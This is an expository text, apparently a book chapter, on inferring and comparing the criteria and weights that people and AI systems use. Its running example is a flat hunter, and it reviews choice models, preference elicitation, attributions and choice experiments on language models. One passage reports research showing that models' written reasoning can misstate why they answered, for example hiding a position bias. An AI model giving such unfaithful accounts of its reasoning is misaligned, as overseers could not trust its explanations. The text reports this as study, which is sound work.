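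Sometimes no weights fit a person's answers. For example, somebody who ranked A above C and C above D would contradict the straight-line model, because under that model anyone who prefers A to C must also prefer D to C. Greco and colleagues name three possible causes: the person's preferences may not be additive, the person may have made a mistake, or the answers may conflict because preferences are unstable or depend on a hidden criterion. Their program can find the smallest set of answers whose removal restores consistency, and the person then decides which answer to withdraw.

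A hidden criterion is worse when it doesn't cause a contradiction, because nothing alerts the analyst to it. Suppose the flat hunter discovers the tram line outside B's bedroom and moves B to last place, so that the ranking is D, A, C, B. Many weights fit this ranking, ranging from 0.32 to 0.52 for area and from 0 to 0.19 for commute. The analyst would conclude that this person wants space and doesn't much mind travelling, when they moved B only because the trams would disturb their sleep. To guard against this, the analyst can ask the person to compare invented flats that differ only on the listed criteria, or ask why they moved B.

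Finding weights compatible with a person's choices is weak evidence that the model is right. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tried to infer weights for 80 evaluators from at most four comparisons each, and found compatible weights for 78. But the evaluators answered only 180 questions, an average of just over two each, so most had little opportunity to contradict themselves.

### Allowing for inconsistent choices

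The methods so far treat every answer as final. Real people choose B over A on Monday and A over B on Thursday, especially when the two are close. Choice models handle this by predicting how often a person will choose each option. The Bradley-Terry model gives each alternative a score and makes the probability of choosing one over another depend on the difference between their scores. A logistic choice model goes further and builds each score from the alternative's attributes:

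P(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(U(*x*) − U(*y*))))

Here U is the additive score and *k* measures consistency. If *k* is 0, the person chooses at random, and as *k* grows they follow their weights more strictly. A person with the flat hunter's weights and a *k* of 20 would choose D over C 93% of the time, but B over A only 66% of the time, because the scores of A and B are 0.03 apart.

Fitting this model to a series of choices gives coefficients that combine a person's weights with their consistency. For this flat hunter, the coefficients would be 10 for rent, 6 for commute and 4 for area. Dividing each by their total of 20 gives the weights: 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Someone with coefficients of 5, 3 and 2 has the same weights but is half as consistent, so only the ratios can be compared between judges. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria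 decision-making* (2026) derives its weights from such ratios and adds a term for option order, so that a habit of picking the first option does not distort the weights.

Under this model, one choice of A over C no longer rules out the AI system's weights. A judge with those weights and a *k* of 20 would still choose A about 8% of the time, compared with 62% for a judge with the person's weights. The choice therefore makes the person's weights about seven times as credible, relative to the system's, as they were before.

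### Picking the next question

Few people will compare dozens of flats to help fit a model, so the model has to infer their weights from a few answers. One approach is to choose the question that should reduce uncertainty about the weights the most (the one with the highest expected information).

Take the flat hunter who has ranked D, B, A, C, and treat every compatible set of weights as equally likely. An interactive system could offer two flats at the same rent, one 30 minutes closer to work and the other 30 square metres larger. That would be nearly a wasted question, because 94% of the compatible weights predict the same answer. It would yield about 0.3 bits, where a yes-or-no question can yield at most 1. A better question would be:

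Two flats are both 50 square metres. One costs 1,000 euros and is 40 minutes from work. The other costs 1,210 euros and is 20 minutes from work. Which would you take?

About 48% of the compatible weights favour the cheaper flat and 52% the closer one, so either answer removes roughly half of them. If the person chooses the cheaper flat, the upper limit on the commute weight drops from 0.45 to 0.40.

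But the flat hunter values 20 minutes at 192 euros, so 210 euros is a close call, and with a *k* of 20 they would give the "wrong" answer 44% of the time. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) designs each question from the utility functions that are still possible and assumes that the person never errs. A system built on that assumption would discard the person's true weights after one wrong answer. A Bayesian system can recover because it shifts probabilities instead of deleting candidates. If it also accounts for the expected noise in the answer, it will tend to choose questions whose options differ more in value to the person.

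The other common approach is minimax regret. Regret is the difference in score between the best flat and the recommended one. For each flat, the system calculates the greatest regret that any compatible weights could produce, then recommends the flat for which this worst case is smallest. If the person has said only that they prefer A to C, the worst cases are 0.125 for D, 0.147 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.75 for C, so the system recommends D. It then looks for the question that would lower the worst case most. "A or D?" is a good choice, because D's worst case falls to 0.034 if the person picks D, and A is certainly the best of the four if they pick A.

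The two approaches stop asking questions at different points. Once the flat hunter has put D first, recommending D carries no regret, so a system that follows minimax regret stops, even though the weight of the commute could still lie anywhere from 0.19 to 0.45. That is precise enough for choosing a flat, but comparing the person's criteria with an AI system's requires a narrower range, so choosing questions by expected information works better for that purpose.

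### Dragging rows into order

*Podium* (Wall, Das and colleagues, 2018) presents a visual tool for disaggregation. The tool shows a table with one alternative per row, initially ranked with equal weight on every attribute. The user drags some rows up or down and presses a button, and the tool infers new weights and applies them to the whole table.

The calculation uses a ranking support vector machine, a machine-learning method that turns ranking into classification. For every pair of rows that the user has moved or marked, the tool subtracts one row's attribute values from the other's and labels the result by which row ranks higher. For example, D minus B gives (0.25, −0.3, 0.2) with the label "better". The method then searches for the weights that separate the two labels by the widest margin. If it had to satisfy every comparison in the ranking D, B, A, C, it would return 0.515, 0.358 and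 0.127, the same weights as the tie-breaking rule above.

Podium penalises violated comparisons rather than requiring the weights to satisfy every one, because Wall and colleagues thought that users would find it frustrating to get no model. A column shows each row's new position beside the one the user gave it. This approach is practical, but a user who overlooks that column can't tell from the weights whether the fit was good.

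The tool also needs at least five rows. If the user has moved fewer, it adds neighbouring rows, assuming that someone who drops a row between two others has judged all three. This seems doubtful if the user was only looking at the row they were moving. On the first attempt, the neighbours' order also comes from the default equal weights, so those weights can influence the result.

Weights in Podium can be negative. In a worked scenario, an imaginary football fan drags five college teams into order, and the tool gives a weight of −1% to rushing average, a measure of attacking play that should help a team. She presses an arrow to raise the weight, and the next model sets it at 7%. A weight with the wrong sign can be a sign of a missing criterion, or of a favourite team that isn't very good. The flat hunter would learn something similar from a model in which longer commutes raised the score.

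### Language models that choose the questions

Pairwise comparisons work only for attributes that somebody has already listed, whereas a language model can ask about anything. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-4 in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, calling the method generative active task elicitation (GATE). They recruited 388 participants for three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. In the GATE conditions, the model questioned each person for five minutes, using invented examples, yes-or-no questions or open questions, and then predicted that person's answers to new cases. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead, and the model predicted their answers from that.

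GATE did better than the written paragraph in 6 of 10 comparisons of final predictions, and in 7 of 10 when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better in every task, though their advantage in the moral task was not statistically significant. People generally found the questions no more demanding than writing. One participant misdescribed their own criteria, writing that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepting an address that ended in .edu.

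Li and colleagues found no sign that the model's questions changed people's judgments. People the model had questioned answered the test cases much like people who had written a paragraph. But comparing the groups could miss changes that went in different directions for different people.

GATE let the model judge which questions would be informative, whereas more recent studies calculate how informative each question would be. *BED-LLM* (2025) had one model question another that was playing a film fan, and repeated this with 200 descriptions of the fan's tastes, each hidden from the questioner. Choosing questions by expected information led to better-rated film recommendations than prompting the model to ask questions. The advantage was clearest when the two models came from different families, which is closer to questioning a human, whose answers a model can't predict from its own. *Learning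 What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains language models to imitate a Bayesian questioner, so they don't have to run the calculation each time.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that does most of its work without a language model. CAPE first learns which preferences tend to go together from complete profiles of other users. It then asks a new user about five criteria, updating its estimates after each answer. Simulated users typically cared about only two to four of the many criteria that could apply, so most random questions were about criteria that didn't matter to them. CAPE's final answers matched the users' preferences at a rate of 80.8%, against 68.5% for a questioner trained by reinforcement learning. CAPE used about 12,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion for the other system.

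Most of the gain came from the learned correlations, while choosing questions cleverly saved only one question per conversation. CAPE uses these correlations to fill in the criteria it never asked about, based on what similar people want. This is a sensible way to pitch an explanation of back pain at the right level, but a guess from other tenants' profiles is much weaker evidence of what a particular flat hunter cares about than that person's own answer. A system that compares criteria should therefore keep guesses separate from answers.

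All these results from 2025 and 2026 rest on simulated users, whose preferences are fixed by construction and who never discover a new consideration while choosing. Bose and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which 29% of frontier models' attempts to elicit preferences left the answer less suited to the user than a generic one. Longer conversations may not solve the problem with real people. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) had a language model interview 46 people for an hour and looked at their decisions in 25 dilemmas about values. The paper's conclusion, stated in its subtitle, is that interviews elicit traits, not decision policies.

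### What people say matters and what they reward

To find out whether stated and inferred weights agree, researchers need both from the same people. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 that provides both. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was for an AI model to be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then held up to seven conversations. In each, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated each answer. Researchers can infer weights from the features of the answers people rated highly.

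Answer length had the strongest influence on ratings, though the survey had never mentioned it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. Lists and headings raised ratings by 1.93 points, and refusals or disclaimers lowered them by 2.14.

The study considered four explanations for why people's stated priorities matched their ratings on attributes as others perceived them, but not on features of the text. First, people may not know what influences their ratings. Second, the researchers may have measured something other than what people meant. Third, the apparent match with perceived attributes may result from averaging, or from some models being better at everything. Fourth, the weights may change with the request.

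There is evidence for the second explanation, since only two of the seven text measures clearly tracked the quality they stood for. A count of numbers and names, for example, was almost unrelated to whether people found an answer factual. The third explanation has less support. When the study paired each priority with perceptions of the wrong attribute, the link vanished (−0.06, against 0.93 for the correct pairs). But perceptions of the seven attributes were so highly correlated across models that averaging may still account for some of the result. Context also mattered, since people rewarded length more when they had written a longer prompt or were discussing a controversial topic.

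People did show insight into their own preferences when they made concrete requests. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Their rankings of the seven abstract attributes had no such predictive value. The software that searched the comments caught only about a fifth of these requests, so the size of the link between requests and weights is uncertain.

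The inferred weights were stable across the whole group for several features, but the estimates for individuals were too unreliable to be of much use. The weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, so people differed substantially in how much length mattered to them. When the study split each participant's conversations in half and estimated the weights twice, the two estimates correlated at 0.02 on average. Simulations show that with so few conversations, even real differences of this size would produce correlations below 0.05. The reasons people gave for their choices were far more repeatable, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.76. However, people can consistently give a reason that did not cause their choice, and these reasons were much more closely related to how good an answer had seemed than to its measurable features.

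Older research on human judges supports the same conclusion. This research, including Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), Reilly and Doherty (1992) and Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), compares the weights judges report with the weights recovered from their judgments. The two partly agree, and how closely depends on the method. In an influential account of the mismatch, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people explain their judgments with general theories of what ought to matter, so their reports are accurate when the theory is right. The PRISM results complicate that account without overturning it. Some of what looked like poor self-knowledge may have been poor measurement by the researchers, and a judge who applies a known rule inconsistently will also appear to lack insight.

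### Which weights to use when they conflict

The first step is to check whether the stated and inferred weights conflict. The flat hunter's do not, because the stated weights are within the set that fits the ranking D, B, A, C. A tool that returned only 0.515, 0.358 and 0.127 could wrongly suggest a conflict.

Suppose someone states the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 but still prefers A to C, even though C scores 0.12 higher by those weights. The system should explain the conflict in terms of the flats: C costs 600 euros more than A but is 35 minutes closer and has 35 more square metres, which is a good trade by the stated weights. The person may then lower the weight on area, change their mind about C, or mention that C is on the fifth floor without a lift. Any of these is better than having the software choose between the two sets of weights.

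If the person isn't available, whether to use inferred weights should depend on what they are for. To predict what somebody will click on next, a system should use inferred weights if it has many of that person's choices. If it has only a handful, the evidence from PRISM favours using a good model of the whole group.

Stated weights are the better default for a recommendation that the person will have to live with and answer for, as long as the person has tested them against concrete trade-offs. Inferred weights reflect everything that influenced the choice, including influences the person would disown. PRISM participants perceived longer answers as more factual, so a system that adopted their inferred weights would write longer answers that were no more accurate. A flat hunter also makes too few choices to estimate weights precisely. The exception is a general statement that fails in an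 ordinary case, like the rule about .com addresses. The choice is then better evidence, because the person had not thought of .edu when stating the rule.

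## Finding out which criteria an AI system uses

The best method for finding out which criteria an AI system uses depends on whether the system is a scoring formula, a trained predictor or a language model. With some systems, an analyst can read the program. With others, the analyst can ask what weight each criterion gets or infer the weights from the system's choices, as with people. Because an AI system can answer thousands of questions, its weights are easier to estimate precisely than one person's.

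### Reading a scoring formula

An analyst can read the flat adviser's weights (0.4 for rent, 0.2 for commute and 0.4 for floor area) from its program, but they mean little without the ranges used to scale each criterion. Suppose the program takes the ends of each scale from the listings currently on the site. At first the rents run from 800 to 1,600 euros. Then a landlord adds a flat at 3,000 euros, whose floor area and commute fall within the existing ranges. Each euro now changes the rent score by less than half as much as before, so a minute of commuting counts as much as 22 euros of rent, up from 8. The weights are unchanged, but flat C now overtakes D, by 0.81 to 0.70.

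The analyst therefore needs the code that turns raw figures into scores as well as the list of weights. That code may also drop some listings before scoring, or use straight-line distance as a proxy for the commute. The analyst can check the program quickly by scoring a test listing. If D's rent rises by 100 euros and the original range is kept, its score should fall by 0.4 × 100/800, or 0.05. Any other result means the program doesn't follow the documented formula.

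### Attributions and weights in trained predictors

Feature attribution is the most common substitute for readable weights in a trained predictor. It divides one prediction among the features that went into it. The best-known method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP starts from the average prediction over a set of reference cases. It then reveals the features of one case one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

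To see what the resulting numbers mean, we can apply SHAP to the flat adviser, whose weights we already know. For an additive score, the calculation reduces to

attribution = weight × (this flat's value − average value in the reference set).

With the four flats as the reference set, the average rent value is 0.5625. D's rent value is 0.75, so its rent attribution is 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.5625) = 0.075. Each flat's attributions add up to its score minus the average score of 0.555.

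| Flat | Rent | Commute | Area | AI system's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.125 | −0.08 | −0.13 | 0.47 |
| B | −0.025 | +0.04 | −0.05 | 0.52 |
| C | −0.175 | +0.06 | +0.15 | 0.59 |
| D | +0.075 | −0.02 | +0.03 | 0.64 |
| *Weight* | *0.4* | *0.2* | *0.4* | |

Rent and area have the same weight, but D's rent attribution is two and a half times its area attribution. For B, the commute matters more than the rent, although it has half the weight. If the reference flats cost 1,000 euros on average, D's rent attribution would be zero. An attribution reflects how unusual a flat is as much as how heavily the system weights a criterion, so it shouldn't be compared with the weight a person gives that criterion.

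Averaging the sizes of a criterion's attributions over many cases comes closer to measuring its weight. Here the averages are 0.1 for rent, 0.05 for commute and 0.09 for area, roughly in proportion to the weights. This works only because the four flats vary about equally on all three criteria. If their rents were nearly identical, rent would look unimportant whatever its weight.

A more direct approach is to change the inputs and watch the prediction. The analyst can raise D's rent by 100 euros, then increase its floor area until the score returns to its original value. For the flat adviser, this takes an extra 6.25 square metres, so the trade-off rate is 16 euros per square metre. If a predictor's features interact, the rate will differ between flats, so the analyst should repeat the test on many flats and report the spread.

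An analyst can also fit a surrogate model, which is a simple model of the predictor's outputs. Hammond did much the same in 1955 when he fitted weighted sums to clinicians' estimates. A global surrogate covers all cases, and a local one covers small variations on a single case. Either kind needs testing on cases it wasn't fitted to, and can mislead even when it fits well on average. For example, if a predictor rejects every flat more than 30 minutes from work, a weighted sum will represent this as a heavy weight on commute, which wrongly implies that a low enough rent could make up for a 35-minute journey.

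Concept-based models put readable criteria into the predictor itself. One stage of the model looks at photos and descriptions and scores named concepts, such as "bright" or "quiet street". The next stage combines those scores, often with weights that anyone can read. A tenant who knows that the street is noisy can correct that score and see whether the recommendation changes. The weakness is in the names. A "bright" score may also pick up whether the flat is newly renovated, and its weight would then cover both. Comparing the concept scores with people's own ratings of the same photos helps to detect this. (Labelling functions, small readable rules that vote on each case, are another way to build in criteria that people can inspect.)

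### A choice experiment on a language model

A language model has no fixed list of inputs, but an analyst can run the same kind of choice experiment on it as on a person:

1. Pick the attributes and their levels, and combine the levels independently. Five rents, five commutes and five floor areas make 125 flats, including an 80-square-metre flat for 800 euros that no landlord would offer. As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains, it is this joint randomization that lets researchers estimate respondents' preferences.
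2. Put each pair to the model in a fresh conversation, in both orders and in several wordings. Keep the rest of the prompt as it will be in real use, including any description of the user.
3. Record the choice. Where the software gives access, also record how likely each answer was. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) builds its measures on the gap between the model's internal scores for the possible answers, which shows how strong a preference is as well as its direction.
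4. Fit a logistic choice model, with a separate term for position, and turn the coefficients into trade-off rates.
5. Predict the model's choices on pairs that played no part in the fitting.

If two flats were equally far from work and one was ten square metres larger, a language model with the flat adviser's weights would choose the larger flat until its rent was 160 euros higher. The person would switch to the smaller flat at a difference of 64 euros. The model and the person would therefore choose different flats whenever the difference in rent was between 64 and 160 euros.

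When the outcome of a choice is uncertain, the experiment must also measure the system's beliefs, because the choice depends on them as well as on how it weighs its criteria. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked language models to diagnose a patient as ill or healthy, or to defer. In a separate conversation, they asked for the probability of illness. Leaving deferral aside, if a model diagnoses illness when it estimates a 20% probability, that makes sense only if missing an illness is at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If its estimate were 50%, the diagnosis would make sense even if the two errors were equally bad. Without the estimate, an analyst could mistake a difference in beliefs about the facts for a difference in criteria.

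### What the models would pay for a hotel room

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* follows most of this procedure. The researchers combined seven attributes of a Hong Kong hotel room into 480 rooms, paired them at random into 240 dilemmas, and asked Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose a room from each pair for a user. The makers of all three have since released newer flagship models. The table gives the extra price per night, in Hong Kong dollars, that each model's choices implied. The last column comes from an earlier survey of people by Masiero, Heo and Pan.

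| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free minibar with alcohol | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

Rooms cost between 1,600 and 3,200 dollars, so Llama's figure for club access exceeds the price of the cheapest room. Gemini's figures were closest to people's for club access, the smartphone and cancellation.

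Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. When the researchers swapped the two rooms in every dilemma, Llama's price for a harbour view fell from 511 to 193 dollars and GPT-4o's rose from 116 to 365, so we can't tell from the table which of those two models values the view more. Llama's price for a higher floor rose from 8 dollars to 28, which is above the human figure. But in both orders, all three models put a much higher price on club access and free cancellation than people did.

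The fitted choice models explained Gemini's choices best, with a pseudo-R² of 0.92, compared with 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for Llama. (A pseudo-R² of 0 means the attributes explain nothing.) Because the researchers wanted to explain the choices, they fitted the models to all of them and kept none for testing. A high pseudo-R² is therefore weaker evidence than correct predictions on new pairs would be. However, when the researchers repeated the experiment with new dilemmas, Gemini's figures stayed much the same, except the one for floors.

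### Choosing between lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on what people value in a life. The economists wrote 28 life stories and randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. A broadly representative sample of 2,907 Americans chose which of two lives they would prefer for themselves, and GPT-5.4 did the same while playing the part of an adult American. The economists ran the model before the human results were public, so it couldn't have learned them from published work.

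GPT-5.4 chose between stories either immediately, by giving a single letter, or after reasoning. The choices of two people who saw the same pair of stories correlated at 0.22. The model's immediate choices correlated with people's at 0.33, and its reasoned choices at 0.36. The model agreed with people more than they agreed with each other partly because it was more consistent. When it saw the same pair again, its immediate choices correlated with its earlier ones at 0.83, compared with 0.49 for people.

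When the model reasoned before choosing, its choices matched people's more often, but its trade-offs were further from theirs. Without reasoning, it put 44% more weight on a long life, relative to income, than people did, and 32% less on hardship at work. Neither gap was statistically significant. With reasoning, it put 126% more weight on a long life and 75% more on hardship, and the gap on longevity was statistically significant. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the model focus on the most salient details of a story, while trading income against years may depend more on intuition. A test of agreement alone would have rated the model higher with reasoning, even though its criteria were then further from people's.

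Measured weights also don't carry over from one version of a model to the next. In immediate choices, the older GPT-4o valued longevity only 5% less than people did, while GPT-4.1 valued it 31% less. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4, so anyone using one of them to advise tenants would need to run the experiment again. A model may also weigh criteria differently when it advises somebody else than when it plays an American choosing a life.

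### Ranking a model's values

The same approach works for broad values, such as privacy or creativity, that have no natural units. In an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a researcher writing as Tim used a public dataset of 43,960 questions, each involving a conflict between two of 3,302 values. An automated grader scored how strongly a model's answer expressed each of the two values. He then ranked all the values for each language model by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons, with an extra term for questions whose wording favoured one side.

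Tim then tested the rankings by fitting them to a random 90% of the contests and predicting the winners of the other 10%, repeating this 50 times. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o, 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini. Newer models have superseded all five.

The differences partly reflect how strong the preferences were. Grok-4's ranking put "dramatic craft" so far above "narrative restraint" that the fitted model gave it a more than 99.9% chance of winning a neutrally worded contest, compared with about 85% for GPT-4.1-mini. But low accuracy doesn't prove that a model has no stable values, because each value appeared in only about 27 contests on average, and some labels are vague.

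Tim also had an automated auditor hold longer conversations with four of the models that had predictable rankings. On 20 pairs of values, the rankings predicted better than chance which value the model would express, though less well for GPT-4.1-mini. In a harder test, rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's favourite values generally didn't make the model less likely to refuse. A ranking from everyday questions may therefore miss hard rules that override it, just as a tenant's weights would miss a rule against ground-floor flats.

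### What models say and what they choose

Asking a language model for its criteria takes seconds, while a choice experiment takes hundreds of queries. But the model's answer is useful only to the extent that its statements match its choices.

*Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) compared the values that models state with the decisions they make, using values such as fairness, privacy and safety in software. The study screened 23 models and used the 15 most stable for the main tasks, but made this comparison for only eight. The eight, all old by now, were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o1-mini, o1-preview, Llama 3.1 405B, WizardLM-2, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4. The models first named and rated the values they considered important and resolved conflicts between them. They then ranked concrete software requirements, each embodying one value.

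Fairness was among the models' five most important values in 99% of runs, but it ranked lower when they prioritized requirements. When asked directly about conflicts between values, the models generally put privacy and fairness above performance, but performance came first or second in the requirements for medical, marketing and streaming software. Safety ranked above autonomy and transparency throughout.

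Yamani and colleagues report that 78% of the comparisons between importance ratings and requirements matched to within two places, and 17.7% matched exactly. With only six values to compare, two unrelated rankings would match to within two places 67% of the time and exactly 17% of the time. An observer could therefore learn little from the ratings about how the models would rank the requirements. This may be only partly due to the models, since they rated many values as equally important, and a requirement that stands for privacy may be a poor example of it.

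*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) provides more encouraging evidence. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters. Each character chose between options of one kind, such as condos or refrigerators, and had randomly drawn weights for five of their attributes. The training examples showed only the choices. After training, the researchers estimated the weights the models had learned by having them make new choices, and asked them in separate conversations to report those weights. Reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random and the models' reports before training were almost unrelated to them. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75.

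A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for under a third of the variation in the inferred weights. The models therefore had some information about their own criteria, but their reports are too imprecise to show whether a model gives floor area a weight of 0.2 or 0.4. Yamin and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout struggled to describe the costs that best explained their medical decisions, and to adopt different costs when told to. A flat hunter who types "give rent a weight of 0.5" therefore can't assume that the model will apply that weight.

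The gap between a model's stated preferences and its choices depends on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that statements matched choices much better when models could give a neutral answer to the abstract questions, since this removed weak preferences. When models could also stay neutral in the concrete scenarios, many did so constantly, and the match fell to zero or below. An AI that advises a tenant on flats has to recommend something, so forcing a choice is the more realistic test. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose, because people often act differently when a choice has consequences. This matters less for an adviser, whose recommendation is already the behaviour that affects the tenant.

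Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can omit some of the criteria that produced the answer. In the life-story experiment, the trade-offs changed when GPT-5.4 reasoned first, which suggests that the reasoning does affect the choice. However, Yamani and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that models' written reasoning can be an unfaithful account of why they gave their answers. For example, a model might explain its choice of flat in terms of rent and commuting when it also favoured that flat for being first on the list. It is safer to treat stated criteria and reasoning as suggestions for which attributes to vary, and to estimate the weights from the model's choices.

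### When the fitted weights mislead

Correlated attributes are the oldest problem. Among the four flats, scores for rent and commute correlate at −0.92, because the flats near work cost more. An analyst who used only real listings could hardly separate the effect of rent on a system's choices from the effect of commute. The analyst can recognise the problem if removing a few pairs or dropping an attribute changes the weights a lot but leaves the predictions about as good.

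Combining the levels independently solves this in principle, but a model may still connect them. It might take a very cheap, large flat for a scam. In the hotel experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro was told that a company was paying for a comfortable stay and was shown three earlier choices of expensive rooms. It then preferred higher prices, apparently because it equated price with comfort. A weight with the wrong sign, as in this case, is one warning, and an absurd willingness to pay is another. When Gemini was given only the business traveller's description, its choices implied a willingness to pay 92,562 dollars a night for club access. Willingness to pay is the weight of an attribute divided by the weight of price, so it becomes very large when price hardly matters.

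The weights a model gives its criteria can change with the wording of the prompt, even when the options stay the same. When the hotel researchers deleted a phrase about breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the club, the price the models put on access fell by almost half. Adding beautiful boats and sunsets to the description of the harbour view nearly doubled the price Gemini put on it and more than quadrupled the price for the other two models. A landlord could similarly gain by writing a longer paragraph about the balcony. Rephrasing the whole description had little effect on Gemini's prices but sometimes turned Llama's negative.

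The labels given to the options can also affect an AI system's answers. Abdel Haq and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 2,500 pairs of stories under different labels. X and Y caused the most bias, while A and B caused little on average. But swapping the order of options A and B still moved the model's reported probability by about 11 percentage points when it was confident, and by about 28 when it was close to undecided. The usual remedy is to average over orders and wordings and report how much the weights vary between them. If an adviser's weight on area ranges from 0.2 to 0.4 across wordings, the flat hunter's weight of 0.2 is not evidence that the two differ.

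The most basic mistake is to fit an additive rule to a system that doesn't follow one. The software will return weights for almost any set of choices. The clearest sign that the weights are meaningless is that they predict choices between unseen pairs poorly. Another sign is a cycle, in which the model chooses D over B, B over C and C over D. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* provides six indices of how well choices meet requirements such as having no cycles. In the medical study, Yamin and colleagues counted how often each decision was the best one under the model's own fitted costs and stated probabilities.

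Repeating the same pairs helps to find the cause. If the answers change between repetitions, the model is inconsistent. If they stay the same but the fitted weights keep mispredicting them, the model probably follows a different kind of rule. In the hotel experiment, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, always chose the first room. Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the cheapest when told that the user was a student on a tight budget. In both cases, the rule describes the model's criteria better than any set of weights.

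## Putting both sets of criteria on one scale

After the interview and the choice experiments, an analyst has two lists of weights for rent, commute and area. The person's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the AI system's are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The analyst would be partly wrong to subtract one list from the other and conclude that rent and commuting matter less to the system and space matters more, even though both judges here use the same criteria, value functions and ranges. With many real systems, the two lists don't even describe the same things.

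Making the lists comparable takes four steps:

1. Match the criteria, so that each criterion on one list has a counterpart on the other or a note that it has none.
2. Match the measures, for example by checking that both judges count the commute in minutes from door to door.
3. Match the ranges, or at least find out which range each weight belongs to.
4. Convert the weights to trade-off rates in natural units.

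The conversion comes first here because it shows why the ranges matter.

### From weights to trade-off rates

With straight-line value functions, the monthly rent that a judge gives up to save one minute of commuting is

(commute weight / commute range) ÷ (rent weight / rent range).

For the person, this is (0.3/50) ÷ (0.5/800), or 9.60 euros. For the AI system, it is (0.2/50) ÷ (0.4/800), or 8 euros. The same calculation for an extra square metre gives 6.40 euros for the person and 16 for the system.

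The two judges therefore value commuting almost equally, but their rates for area differ by a factor of two and a half. Their weights differ on all three criteria only because weights must sum to 1, so a higher weight on area lowers the other two. If the system's rate for area fell to 6.40 euros and nothing else changed, its weights would be 0.53, 0.26 and 0.21, close to the person's.

The conversion also changes what we can infer from the flat hunter's ranking of D, B, A, C. The system's weights on rent and area both fell outside the weights that fit that ranking. Converted to trade-off rates, the weights that fit give roughly 6 to 15 euros for a minute, which includes the system's rate of 8, and 0 to 11 euros for a square metre, which is below the system's rate of 16. If value functions are straight lines, the ranking is evidence of a disagreement only about space.

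Now suppose the analyst widens the rent scale to run from 400 to 2,000 euros. The person would still pay the same extra rent for a commute one minute shorter or a home one square metre larger. Moving from the worst to the best level is then worth 1,600 euros for rent, 480 for commute and 320 for area. Dividing each by their total of 2,400 gives the new weights.

| | Person, rent 800–1,600 € | Person, rent 400–2,000 € | AI system, rent 800–1,600 € | AI system, rent 400–2,000 € |
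|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent weight | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Commute weight | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Area weight | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Euros per minute | 9.60 | 9.60 | 8 | 8 |
| Euros per square metre | 6.40 | 6.40 | 16 | 16 |

The person's weight on rent has risen by a third, but they would make all the same choices. Any measure of distance between the old and new weights would show a change even though the person's criteria are the same.

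A system can also have the same weights as a person but make different trade-offs. Suppose another system reports the person's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but its rent scale runs from 400 to 2,000 euros. It then gives up 19.20 euros for a minute and 12.80 euros for a square metre, twice the person's rates, and recommends flat C.

*Multi-criteria analysis*, a UK government manual last amended in 2009, says the choice of scale should not affect the ranking. That requires the weights to change with the scale, but Parnell and Trainor (2009) observe that many analysts who don't know the mathematics assess weights by importance alone.

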